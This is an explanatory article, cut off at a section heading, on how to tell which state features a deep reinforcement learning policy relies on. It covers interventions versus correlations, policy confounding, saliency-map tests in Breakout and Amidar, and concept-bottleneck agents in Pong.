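# Explaining Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies: Finding Which State Features an Agent's Actions Depend On

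## What it means for a policy to rely on a feature

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to act in an environment such as a video game or a simulated greenhouse. At each step, the agent receives a description of its situation, called the state, and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. A state is a list of features, such as a ball's height, a temperature, or the brightness of one pixel, each with its own range of values. The policy, usually written π, is the rule that maps states to actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to actions, where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in state s.

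Training searches for a policy with a high return. The return is the sum of the rewards from a given moment on, usually with a discount that makes later rewards count for less: r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1. The state value V(s) is the expected return from state s if the agent follows its policy. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in s and then follows its policy. Because V and Q predict the return rather than choose actions, a feature can strongly affect them without affecting the policy π at all.

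In a small problem, a table can hold all these numbers. When there are too many states for a table, deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks instead. Saulières (2026) mentions two well-known designs in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*. The Deep Q-Network (DQN) approximates Q, and the agent can then take the action with the highest value. Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic learns a policy and a value function together.

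Every weight in such a policy can be inspected, but there is no simple way to get from the weights to an explanation such as "it brakes because of the pedestrian". By contrast, if a thermostat turns the heater on whenever 0.9 times one reading plus 0 times another falls below 16, the zero shows that the second reading has no effect. A network passes its inputs through layers of weighted sums with nonlinear functions between them, so the effect of one feature depends on the values of the others, and no single weight records it.

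The reason to find out which features a policy relies on is that its return does not show this. Two policies can earn the same return by relying on different features. One may use a shortcut, a feature that predicts the right action in training but is not what the task is about. For example, some agents that play the Atari game Pong depend on the opponent's paddle. Such a policy's return stays high until the feature stops predicting the right action. Another policy may act on a sensitive attribute through a feature correlated with it, or may contain an error that training never exposed. A developer who knows which feature is at fault can try to repair the policy. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that, for models in general, a wrong explanation hides the source of the error and leads developers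 to repair the wrong thing.

### Reliance, correlation and relevance

A policy π relies on feature i in state s if changing that feature alone, while every other input stays fixed, would change the policy's action probabilities. Formally, there must be some value x such that π(· | s with feature i set to x) differs from π(· | s). This definition describes an intervention. In causal theory, do(B = warm) means that someone sets B to "warm", regardless of what would ordinarily determine its value. Conditioning on B = warm instead selects the occasions when B happened to be warm, along with everything that usually accompanies a warm B.

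To test whether a policy relies on a feature, one changes the number that enters the network. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) distinguishes the true features of an object in the world from the inputs to the algorithm. For example, one can test whether a policy relies on a thermometer by changing the reading without changing the room. The distinction is convenient because the test then requires no theory of how rooms warm up, only the fact that the inputs cause the output.

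A feature is correlated with an action if the two vary together in the logs of the agent's play. Relevance is a property of the task, and *Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) defines it exactly, using sets of variables that are sufficient to predict rewards and transitions in every state. Such a set is minimal if removing any variable would make it insufficient, and a variable that appears in no minimal set is superfluous. Neither correlation nor relevance establishes that a policy relies on a feature. A policy can ignore a variable that the task requires or depend on a superfluous one.

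*Null importance* (2026) also quantifies the effect of an intervention. It defines a feature's causal relevance as the largest divergence between the distributions of the response under any two forced values of that feature. This is zero exactly when forcing the feature never changes the distribution. For policies, however, a distribution over all states can hide an effect that is present in each of them. Suppose a policy acts when exactly one of two lamps is lit, and the second lamp is lit at random half the time. The policy acts half the time whether the first lamp is forced on or off, but switching the first lamp reverses the action in every state. The definition of reliance therefore has to hold the other inputs fixed in each state.

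### Two sensors and one heater

In a hypothetical example, a heater has two sensors, A and B, which each report "cold" or "warm". The policy turns the heater on when A reports "cold" and ignores B. Throughout training, B copied A's reports.

In the log, both sensors correlate perfectly with the action, and neither adds any information about it once the other is known. The log alone is therefore not enough to tell which sensor the policy relies on, but changing one reading by hand reveals the difference. On a cold day, setting A to "warm" turns the heater off, while setting B to "warm" leaves it on.

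The difficulty does not come from a poor choice of statistic. Consider four policies that training could equally well have produced:

| Heater is on if | A cold, B cold | A warm, B cold | A cold, B warm | A warm, B warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A is cold | on | off | on | off |
| B is cold | on | on | off | off |
| both are cold | on | off | off | off |
| either is cold | on | on | on | off |

Only the first and last columns ever occurred, and there all four policies agree. Since they act alike, they also heat the room alike, and so they meet the same later states and leave the same log. Any statistic of logged states and actions is a function of the log, and must therefore give the same answer for all four. But they differ in what they rely on. It follows that no such statistic can separate perfect duplicates, however ingenious it is or however long the log. One needs either an intervention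 or access to the network itself, where one might find, say, that no connection leads from B to the output. (Real duplicates are rarely perfect. If the sensors differed once in ten thousand readings, the log would hold some evidence, all of it in those few rows.)

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health-survey records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years. The model used age, income ratio, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference, but not body mass index. They then scored five features, including body mass index, with two versions of the Shapley value, which divides credit among features. The version that conditions on observed values gave body mass index some credit because it correlates with features the model did use. The version that breaks the dependence between features gave it zero.

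Chen and colleagues think the first version, based on association, suits questions about the world behind the data, while intervention suits questions about a particular model. When they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, spreading credit over correlated genes identified more of those 40. A trained policy is a particular model, so on this view we should use intervention to find which features it relies on.

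A standing objection to interventions is that they produce what Chen and colleagues call "impossible data points". In training, A was never cold while B was warm, so the network's response to that input may be an accident of how it extrapolates. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that some statisticians prefer conditional scores in risk management because interventional scores can be implausibly large when features are highly correlated. The objection is weak for the heater, because a broken sensor would produce exactly this state. It is stronger when the altered input is a picture that no game could display. In either case, the definition of reliance still holds, but the objection limits how much one intervention can reveal about behaviour in states that the agent will actually meet.

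### When the policy makes its own correlations

B duplicates A because somebody wired it to A. In reinforcement learning, one feature can duplicate another without such wiring, because the policy determines which states the agent visits and therefore which features are correlated. Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding.

Their main example is a small T-shaped maze. The agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start, but can keep past observations in memory. It earns +1 for reaching the goal of the matching colour and −1 for reaching the other, and loses 0.1 per step. At first it has to remember the signal all the way to the goal. Once it has settled on one path for green and another for purple, its location reveals which signal it received, so it no longer needs to remember the signal. Under this settled policy, reaching the green goal earns +1. If someone places the agent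 at the green goal instead, the reward may be +1 or −1, because the signal could have been either colour.

Suau and colleagues trained agents in this maze and evaluated them in a copy with a patch of ice that pushes the agent from one path to the other. They used PPO, an algorithm that learns only from experience collected by its current policy, and averaged the results over ten random seeds. Return on the icy maze first rose with training and then fell as the agents committed to their paths. DQN, which learns from a store of older experience, did well in both mazes when the store held 100,000 experiences and got worse on the ice when it held 10,000. PPO also kept performing well when random actions replaced a fifth of the agent's own. The grid worlds are deliberately simple, and Suau and colleagues leave open how strong the effect is in realistic settings.

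The agent uses the initial signal only for its first move. After that, it chooses actions based on its location, with no loss of score, even though the task requires the signal. This is hard to see in a log of ordinary play because the signal matches the final turn every time, so someone using correlational analysis would conclude that the agent follows the signal to the end.

Features that record what the agent has just done raise a related problem. Situations tend to change slowly, so the last action often predicts the next one well, whether or not the policy uses it. The clearest experiments come from imitation learning, in which a network copies an expert's recorded actions instead of learning from reward. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images showing the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on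 whenever the driver brakes, and the network learns to brake when the light is on, treating an effect of braking as its cause.

They reproduced the pattern in several control tasks by adding the previous action to the observations. In Pong, they printed a symbol for it on the screen. The network with the symbol predicted held-out expert actions better than the network without it, but scored lower when it played. They also cite driving results from an earlier study, in which a policy that saw the car's recent path predicted the expert better than one that did not, but covered a distance of 144.92, compared with 268.95 for the other. So a policy can predict logged actions well while relying on the wrong feature. *Breaking Habits* (2025) notes that the learner does not help create the correlations in this work, whereas in policy confounding it does. The problem is, if anything, worse for a reinforcement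 learner, because its own habits keep adding to the evidence for them. According to the studies Suau and colleagues review, agents have used timers, body postures and sequences of previous actions in this way.

To solve the dashboard problem, de Haan and colleagues propose setting the light on or off and checking whether the expert's braking changes, which it does not. The same test works on a policy, but it is ambiguous for past actions. Changing the last action could mean overwriting only the entry in the state that records it, or it could mean supposing that the agent really had acted differently, in which case the car would now be somewhere else and many other features would also differ.

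### Direct effects and total effects

Wang, Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Explanation for Reinforcement Learning*, built a measure on the second supposition. They criticise most earlier work as associational and offer causal importance in its place. They start from a causal graph of the state features and the action, assume that its arrows are known, and learn from recorded play the function that belongs to each arrow. To score a feature in a given state they first recover the unobserved influences at that moment. They then raise the feature by a small amount δ, let every feature downstream of it respond, and compute the new action a′. The importance is |a′ − a| / δ. (In practice they average over a rise and a fall.)

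Their small example shows the difference. Let S₂ = kS₁ + U, where U is an outside influence, and let the action be c₁S₁ + c₂S₂² plus terms that do not matter here. Changing S₁ by δ while holding S₂ fixed gives an importance of c₁. If S₂ is allowed to respond, the importance becomes c₁ + c₂k(k(2S₁ + δ) + 2U), because S₁ then affects the action both directly and through S₂.

In Wang and colleagues' collision-avoidance example, a car must reach an endpoint as fast as possible and stop there. Its state contains its velocity, its distance X from the start and its distance D to the end, but the policy uses only D to decide whether to accelerate or brake. They find that X and D both reach a peak importance of 0.502 around when the car begins to brake. The older kind of method behind saliency maps, which alters one input and measures how the output changes, would give X an importance of zero throughout.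 They consider this a flaw because X causes the change in D.

Under the definition of reliance used here, zero is the right answer, because changing X alone does not change the policy's action. The label "associational" is slightly misleading, since altering one input of a network while holding the rest fixed is itself an intervention on the network. This measure shows which inputs the network uses, while the measure from Wang and colleagues shows what would happen to the action if something in the world were different. The second is also worth knowing, and Wang and colleagues fairly point out that a car cannot move away from the start while its distance to the end stays the same, so changing X alone gives an invalid state. But their measure cannot identify which of two duplicate features a policy uses. If B copies A and the policy depends only on B, A still receives full credit through B.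 In their irrigation example, the measure even gives importance to rainfall, which is not among the policy's inputs.

Wang and colleagues also try a version that measures the change in Q instead of the change in the action, but a feature can affect Q without affecting the action. For example, pests reduce the crop and so lower Q, but they have no bearing on how much water to apply. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend the action-based version by default. That version has a weakness when there are only a few possible actions. In Blackjack, adding one point to the player's hand usually doesn't change whether the policy draws or sticks, so the hand scores zero at most steps even though it is crucial to the decision. A zero after one small change is therefore poor evidence that a policy ignores a feature. Trying larger changes can help, as can checking the action probabilities if the policy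 has them.

### Kinds of explanation, and faithfulness

A local explanation accounts for one action in one state, while a global explanation describes the whole policy. The last heater in the table, which is on if either sensor is cold, shows why one cannot replace the other. When both sensors are cold, changing either one alone leaves the heater on, so the policy relies on neither in that state. When both are warm, changing either one turns the heater on. An analyst who tested only states where both sensors were cold would wrongly conclude that the policy never relies on either.

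Saulières also distinguishes explanations by timing. Post-hoc explanations come after training and leave the policy unchanged. They include saliency maps and surrogates, which are readable models, such as decision trees, that imitate the policy. An intrinsic explanation is available when the policy itself has a readable form, such as a short list of rules. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that a claim that a model is readable by design still needs testing. Researchers had regarded attention weights, which some language networks compute for each word, as a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on that.

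Such a test should measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes. Jacovi and Goldberg contrast it with plausibility, how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system, because sensible-looking highlights would tell them when to trust the model, but the highlights would not reflect how the model reached its answer. From this they infer that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether the explanation was accurate would not need it. They also expect every method to fail on some input, so they call for degrees of faithfulness rather than a verdict of faithful or unfaithful.

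How much a policy appears to rely on a feature also depends on the measure. Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders, and they argue that anyone choosing a measure must justify it by how the explanation will be used. Two of the three are sufficiency, which measures whether the highlighted features alone are enough to sustain the output, and comprehensiveness, which measures whether removing them changes the output. Suppose an explanation of the either-sensor heater on a cold day highlights only A, and a missing reading counts as "warm". With A alone the heater stays on, so the explanation is perfectly sufficient. Without A the heater also stays on, because B is still cold, so comprehensiveness is zero. An engineer who wants to know whether the heater would keep working without sensor A needs comprehensiveness.

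## Breakout and Amidar: testing what saliency maps seem to show

In Breakout, an Atari game, the player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents often open a narrow tunnel at one side of the wall, so that the ball gets above the bricks and quickly destroys many of them. Claims about how agents do this often rest on saliency maps, which are heat maps over a game frame that score each region by its effect on the network's output. A high score around the tunnel suggests that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) tested that inference by moving the tunnel. They also tested two inferences about Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man.

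### How the maps are made

The simplest kind of saliency map is the gradient map, also called a Jacobian map. It gives the derivative of a network output with respect to each pixel's brightness. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Schaul and colleagues, 2015) presents such maps for a network that computes the state value V(s) separately from the advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which measures how much better an action is than the policy's average. One map shows |∇ₛV(s)| for the value, and the other shows |∇ₛA(s, a*)| for the best action a*. In the racing game Enduro, the value map highlighted the displayed score and the horizon, where new cars appear. The advantage map, the only one of the two that bears on the choice of action, was nearly dark until a car was directly ahead.

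Gradients describe tiny changes in brightness, which usually mean nothing in the game, and the resulting maps are often hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blur part of the frame instead. To score the location (i, j) in a frame I, they compute

Φ(I, i, j) = I ⊙ (1 − M) + B ⊙ M

Here B is a blurred copy of the whole frame and ⊙ multiplies two images pixel by pixel. The mask M is close to 1 at (i, j) and falls towards 0 around it in a bell curve with a variance of 25. The result is the original frame with one smudge. If the smudge covers the ball, the network has less information about where the ball is. The score is half the squared change in the policy's output:

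S(i, j) = ½ ‖u(I) − u(Φ(I, i, j))‖²

The vector u holds the logits, one number per action. The softmax function turns them into action probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Greydanus and colleagues repeat the calculation for every fifth pixel in each direction and make a second map by replacing u with V.

Adding 1 to every logit doesn't change the action probabilities, but this formula still gives a positive score. Greydanus and colleagues used logits because the maps were sharper. They also blur only the newest frame, and their agents have a memory, so an object may look less important than it is if the network can carry over its position from earlier frames.

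Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, score whole objects. Their program finds each object by comparing the frame with small template images, paints over it in the background colour to get a new state sₒ, and computes w = Q(s, a) − Q(sₒ, a) for the chosen action a. The object raised the estimated return if w is positive and lowered it if w is negative.

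Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, object that these methods highlight too much. In one of their chess positions, a bishop move traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it lowers the value of every move, so both the blur formula and the object formula mark it as important. Their alternative, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), compares the chosen action with the others. It first applies the softmax to the Q-values and measures how far the chosen action's share falls after the perturbation. This fall is Δp. It then applies the softmax to the remaining actions alone, before and after the perturbation, and takes the Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the two results, which is zero if they are identical. From this it computes K = 1/(1 + D), which is close to 1 if the perturbation barely disturbed the other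 actions relative to each other. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which is low if either is low:

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

Suppose a Breakout agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. The values are 2 for left and 1 each for right and staying put, so it goes left. The softmax share of left is e² / (e² + e + e) = 0.576. If blurring the ball lowers the value of left to 1, its share falls to a third, so Δp = 0.243. The other two actions still have equal values, so D = 0 and K = 1. The score is 2 × 0.243 / 1.243 = 0.39. The table adds two more perturbations.

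| Perturbed feature | Q(left) | Q(right) | Q(stay) | Object formula w | Δp | K | SARFA score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 | 1 | | | | |
| ball | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.39 |
| displayed score | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| one brick | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.46 |

The object formula gives the ball and the displayed score the same saliency, even though hiding the displayed score lowers every Q-value equally and leaves the action unchanged. SARFA gives the displayed score zero, which is correct for a question about the policy. The policy does rely on the brick, because without it the agent would go right instead of left. The object formula gives the brick zero because removing it doesn't change the value of left. SARFA gives it a high saliency, even though the formula includes K to discount features that mainly affect the other actions. K only lowers the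 brick's saliency from 0.50 to 0.46, but for someone asking what the policy relies on, that change is in the wrong direction.

Puri and colleagues evaluated SARFA mostly through tests with chess players, which measure whether its maps are plausible to people rather than whether they are faithful to the agent. Three strong players marked the important pieces in 100 puzzles, and SARFA's maps matched their marks better than the older methods' maps did. SARFA's maps also helped other players solve puzzles.

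### Frames that the game never draws

In normal play, the game draws each frame from its state, such as the positions of the ball and the bricks, and the network turns that frame into an action. Atrey and colleagues point out that a saliency method alters the frame after the game has drawn it. The result can be a frame with a smudged ball, which Breakout would not draw for any arrangement of ball, paddle and bricks. The network was not trained on such frames, so a bright region in the saliency map could mean either that the policy relies on the object there or that the network reacts to smudges.

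Greydanus and colleagues chose a blur partly for this reason. A grey square adds its own edges and colour, and might make an image classifier more confident that it sees an elephant. Puri and colleagues also list invalid states as a limitation of SARFA, noting that it could remove the paddle from Pong.

How unnatural a masked frame is depends on what the mask covers. Painting over a brick in the background colour makes it look as if the ball has destroyed that brick, except that the displayed score no longer matches. Painting over the paddle gives a frame that can never occur. Painting over the tunnel changes nothing, because the tunnel is already background. Puri and colleagues concede that a method that only removes things cannot show the importance of empty chess squares, and the same applies to a gap in a wall. Blurring can still have an effect near a tunnel, because it smears the surrounding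 bricks into the gap.

The choice of perturbation affects the maps a great deal. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods, including SARFA and the blur method, on DQN agents for four games. In their insertion test, they start with a fully obscured frame and uncover 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the input, beginning with those that the map ranks highest. If the map is faithful, the network's output for the originally chosen action should recover quickly, which gives a large area under the curve. They obscured frames either with black or with random noise, and used randomly generated maps as a baseline. These are the mean areas for SARFA over 1,000 states of each game, with the advantage as the output:

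| Game | SARFA, black | Random map, black | SARFA, noise | Random map, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 1.70 | 0.06 | −0.74 | −0.22 |
| Breakout | 0.53 | 0.07 | −0.92 | −0.76 |
| Frostbite | 1.22 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Space Invaders | 0.59 | 0.13 | 0.79 | 0.89 |

SARFA does better than random maps in every game when the insertion test uses black, but in none when it uses noise. Some of the losses are narrow, and in Space Invaders the standard deviation across states is 3.7. When Huber and colleagues made SARFA's maps with noise instead, it did well on the noise test in Pac-Man, Frostbite and Space Invaders, but only about as well as random maps on the black test. The maps therefore show how sensitive the network is to one kind of damage. The insertion test cannot determine which kind is right, because it too uses frames the game never draws.

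Their results also depend on which output is being explained. SARFA did best at finding pixels that matter for the advantage when the test used black, while simple occlusion with a black patch did better for the state value in most games. None of the SARFA maps they inspected highlighted the displayed score, which the other methods regularly marked. This fits the invented example above. However, their appendix gives K as the divergence D itself instead of 1/(1 + D), and the ball in the example would score zero under that formula. If their code follows the appendix, they tested a different version of SARFA from the one Puri and colleagues proposed.

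Huber and colleagues also checked whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced its weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and measured how much each map changed. Randomising the output layer should change a map considerably, because that layer turns the earlier layers' output into a choice of action. The blur method's maps changed much less than those from occlusion. Replacing the blur with black made little difference, but scoring only the chosen action, instead of summing changes over all actions, largely corrected this weak response.

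### From a bright region to a testable claim

In a pool of 90 papers, Atrey and colleagues found 11 that used saliency maps as evidence about an agent's behaviour. These papers made 46 separate claims, of which 21 relied on gradient maps, 11 on perturbation maps, 5 on object maps, and 9 on maps from attention layers inside the network. In every claim, researchers took a bright region to be something the agent focuses on, and in 40 they went on to explain the behaviour. Only 3 came with further experimental evidence.

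Some of the claims would be hard to test at all. One states that an agent in the submarine game Seaquest "misunderstood" a diver as an enemy, and it is unclear what observation would show otherwise. Atrey and colleagues therefore propose a template:

{concepts X} are salient ⟹ the agent has learned {representation R}, resulting in {behaviour B}

In the tunnel claim, X is the bricks, R is the ability to identify a partly finished tunnel, and B is moving the paddle to send the ball towards it. One can test this claim by moving the tunnel. If the network recognises tunnels, the brightness should follow.

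Checking such predictions requires the right kind of change. Atrey and colleagues call a change a distortion if it alters pixels without altering the state of the game, as blurs and most other saliency perturbations do. A semantics-preserving intervention changes the state but keeps the concept in question intact, as mirroring the screen does for a tunnel. A "fat-hand" intervention also alters the concept of interest. For example, teleporting the player changes its distance from every enemy. Atrey and colleagues recommend semantics-preserving interventions for testing claims about behaviour. They carried theirs out in ToyBox, a reimplementation of Atari games in which a researcher can set every part of the state. The game then draws the frame from that state, which avoids smudging the image.

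These frames can still be unfamiliar to the agent, which never saw a Breakout wall shifted sideways in training, even though ToyBox can draw one. Whether a change preserves the meaning of a scene is also a human judgement, and Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that the agent's categories may differ from ours.

### Moving the tunnel

Atrey and colleagues trained their agents for 40 million iterations with A2C, a variant of Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic. In a Breakout frame where the tunnel was salient, they shifted the wall sideways by varying amounts. The tunnel became less salient when the wall moved left and more salient when it moved right. Since the paddle was on the right, they also moved the ball and paddle to the far left along with the bricks. Separately, they mirrored the wall alone, and then the wall, ball and paddle together. The saliency did not carry over to the new tunnel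 in either version.

They conclude that the tunnel and the brightness are confounded by location. One would expect this if the agent nearly always opens the tunnel in the same place, because the network then has little need to distinguish a tunnel from that part of the screen. This would be another case of policy confounding, as in the T-shaped maze.

The experiment refutes the claim that this agent recognises tunnels wherever they are. The policy may still rely on the gap in its usual place. Atrey and colleagues present the result in pictures and curves but do not quantify the effect, and they measured the saliency map rather than the ball's path. A more direct test of B would move the tunnel and record where the agent sends the ball.

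The original evidence also gave a reason for doubt. Greydanus and colleagues wrote that their Breakout agent enters a "tunneling mode" within a single frame, and that the far left of the wall then stays salient for 70 frames, but they were describing the saliency map of the value network. A tunnel makes a high return likely, so V should rise as one forms, whether or not the policy uses the tunnel to decide where to move the paddle.

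### The score and the enemies in Amidar

In Amidar, the player has to cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. Atrey and colleagues noticed that the displayed score was often as bright on the saliency maps as the player's own figure. They hypothesised that the agent uses the score to guide its movement around the board and so follows similar paths from game to game. Amidar is deterministic, meaning that the same actions always lead to the same game, so the agent might use the score to find its place on a memorised route.

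They tested four ways of falsifying the displayed score:

- resetting it to 0 every 5 to 20 steps
- replacing it with a random number from 1 to 200 every 5 to 20 steps
- fixing it for the whole game at a number from 0 to 200
- starting it at 3,000 and lowering it by 1 to 20 at every step

They then compared the reward and the saliency of the score with those in an unaltered game, over the first 1,000 steps and 50 samples. The reward differed from the original in all four versions, usually because the agent died early, and the agent played worse when the score changed erratically. The saliency of the score hardly changed, so a map looked much the same whether the displayed score helped or harmed the agent's play.

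To quantify this, Atrey and colleagues correlated the change in reward with the change in saliency. For object maps, the coefficients were 0.274 for the resets, 0.142 for the random numbers, 0.041 for the fixed score and 0.119 for the falling score. They describe all but one as statistically insignificant, but their table lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. The relationship is better described as real but weak, since even the largest coefficient accounts for less than 8% of the variance. Part of the correlation may come from how they handled early deaths. They carried the last reward forward and set the saliency to zero, so one early death moved both numbers away from the original.

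This case partly supports saliency maps, although it is usually cited as evidence against them. Changing only the displayed score changed how well the agent played, so the policy does rely on the score. The maps had highlighted a feature that a person watching the game would probably have dismissed as irrelevant. But they could not show how the policy uses it. The same region would be bright whether the policy looked up actions by score, used the score as a rough clock, or reacted to large jumps in it.

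In the last case, enemies seemed to get brighter on the saliency map as they approached the player. The hypothesis was that the agent has learned to identify nearby enemies and so avoids them. Over 1,000 frames of ordinary play, Atrey and colleagues measured each enemy's distance from the player and its saliency on the object map. They then moved salient enemies closer or further away and measured again. If the hypothesis is right, distance and saliency should be clearly negatively correlated both times.

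| Enemy | Object map, observed | Object map, enemy moved | Blur map, observed | Blur map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.298 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

On the object maps, Atrey and colleagues see no correlation even in ordinary play, and present the hypothesis as a pattern that human observers imagined. That is mostly fair, although enemy 4 does show the expected trend and enemy 3 a significant one in the opposite direction. (The value of −0.298 for enemy 2 is probably a misprint for −0.030, because its reported p-value is 0.35.)

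In the blur maps from ordinary play, all five enemies were brighter when they were close, and the correlations were highly significant, so the observers would have been right about the pattern. When the experimenters set the distance themselves, only enemy 1 kept a significant correlation, and it was weaker. Something other than distance, perhaps the part of the board where close encounters tend to happen, must account for much of the original pattern. However, the samples for the other four enemies were smaller, so the tests could have missed weak effects.

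As with the tunnel, this tests whether the map varies with distance, not whether the agent's actions depend on distance. An agent could respond to every enemy, near or far, and its maps would still give the same result.

### Maps as a source of hypotheses

Atrey and colleagues still recommend saliency maps as an exploratory tool for forming hypotheses, which experiments should then test. This is worthwhile only if some of those hypotheses turn out to be true and people would have missed them without the maps.

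Some interpretations have held up when checked, including the 3 claims in the survey that came with further evidence. Annasamy and Sycara suspected from their maps that a Ms. Pac-Man agent had memorised positions, so they placed an extra pellet next to a path it had taken in training. The agent ignored the pellet and continued along its route. Their Space Invaders agent seemed to have a fixed habit of shooting from the left. When they inverted the formation of enemy ships, it still shot from the left and failed. Rupprecht and colleagues inferred from generated images that a Seaquest agent did not understand that it had to surface for oxygen. When they watched it play, they found that it died mainly from suffocation. However, three successes are few, and researchers have little reason to publish a hunch from a map that further tests did not support.

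In a more controlled test, Greydanus and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert and added pixels at the top of each frame that revealed the expert's most likely action. Control agents saw random values in the same place. Both groups scored at or above human level, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps differed clearly between the two groups in all three games. Among 31 students, the share who picked the control agent as the more robust one rose from 35.5% to 58.1% after they saw the maps. However, the cue was small, isolated and extremely informative, so it was close to the easiest kind of shortcut to find.

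Saliency methods have also helped with debugging. Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro (2020), in *Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, used guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network. One of their agents had two programming errors but still scored over 3,000 points, about as many as a comparable network without them. Its maps for the advantage looked normal, but those for the value were chaotic, which led the researchers to a layer with the wrong connections and a mistake in merging the value and advantage streams. Earlier work on image classifiers found that guided backpropagation partly acts as an edge detector, whatever the network has learned. Rosynski and colleagues dispute that this holds for game-playing agents. The debugging result holds either way, because one can confirm a wiring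 error in the code.

When saliency maps are used to generate hypotheses, missed features are a more serious problem than false alarms. Experiments will weed out false alarms, but nobody designs an experiment for a region that stays dark. Saliency methods can miss features in several known ways. Masking cannot highlight an empty space, blurring one frame may miss what the agent remembers, and changing one region at a time misses features that can substitute for each other, like the two sensors of the either-sensor heater. When it matters that a policy does not use some feature, that feature needs a direct test even if no map has ever highlighted it.

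More recent work tries to rely less on individual impressions of the maps. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes earlier uses as mainly exploratory and lacking in systematic, quantitative analysis. It studies agents' attention patterns using layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network to divide an output among the inputs. It builds on studies that followed maps during training, including one from 2021 in which Atari agents' maps came to resemble human gaze as the agents improved. Saulières notes that such comparisons can also help explain an agent's failures.

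Measuring correlations addresses the complaint that people read what they like into a heat map, but it does not replace interventions on the game. In Amidar, the blur maps gave five highly significant correlations for the enemies, and four of those correlations disappeared when researchers moved the enemies.

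## Pong: agents that depend on the opponent's paddle

The saliency maps for Pong looked so sensible that they gave no reason to investigate further, unlike those for Amidar, which highlighted a feature that looked irrelevant but turned out to affect play. Pong is an Atari game in which two paddles on opposite sides of the screen hit a ball back and forth, and a player wins a point when the other misses. The first to reach 21 points wins, so the final score (points won minus points lost) lies between −21 and 21. The agent moves one paddle up and down, and a fixed program moves the other.

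Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained convolutional networks to play Pong with PPO. The agents scored 16.4 on average, compared with 14.6 for a human player and −20.7 for random actions. Importance maps (also called saliency maps) highlighted the ball and both paddles, as did maps of DQN agents. These maps seem to show that the agents track the ball and aim it past the opponent, and the researchers began to doubt this only after building a second kind of agent, whose decisions a person can read.

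### A policy with readable layers

The second agent uses concept bottlenecks, which are layers that force a policy to decide from named, human-readable quantities. Earlier concept bottlenecks mostly described single objects in images, such as their colour or position. Delfosse and colleagues added a layer for relations between objects, because a game often depends on where one thing is relative to another. They call the result a Successive Concept Bottleneck Agent, or SCoBot. It has three parts:

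- The object extractor turns the latest frames into a list of objects with their properties, including type, size, colour, and current and previous position.
- The relation extractor applies a fixed list of functions to those objects, such as the distance between two objects along one axis, or an object's speed. People choose the functions, and this part learns nothing.
- The action selector chooses an action from the resulting numbers. During training it is a small neural network with two layers of 64 units. Afterwards, a decision tree replaces it.

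Suppose the agent's paddle is 100 pixels from the top of the screen, the ball is at 80 and the opponent's paddle is at 82. The object extractor outputs these three positions along with the other properties. The relation extractor computes that the ball is 20 pixels higher than the agent's paddle and the opponent's paddle is 18 pixels higher than the agent's. The action selector then moves the agent's paddle up, and one can look up which of the two distances it used.

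In the experiments, a program called OCAtari read the objects from the game's memory, so the first part was almost free of errors. To imitate a realistic detector, Delfosse and colleagues made it miss objects 5% of the time and added random errors of about 3 pixels to their positions. Performance dropped noticeably in only one of the nine games they tested, Kangaroo, but this check used a neural action selector rather than the tree. A more basic limitation is that the policy can only use quantities on the list. For example, Delfosse and colleagues note that their concepts do not cover the maze in Ms. Pac-Man. If an important quantity is missing, the agent has to act without it, and its explanations will never include it.

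### Turning the network into a tree

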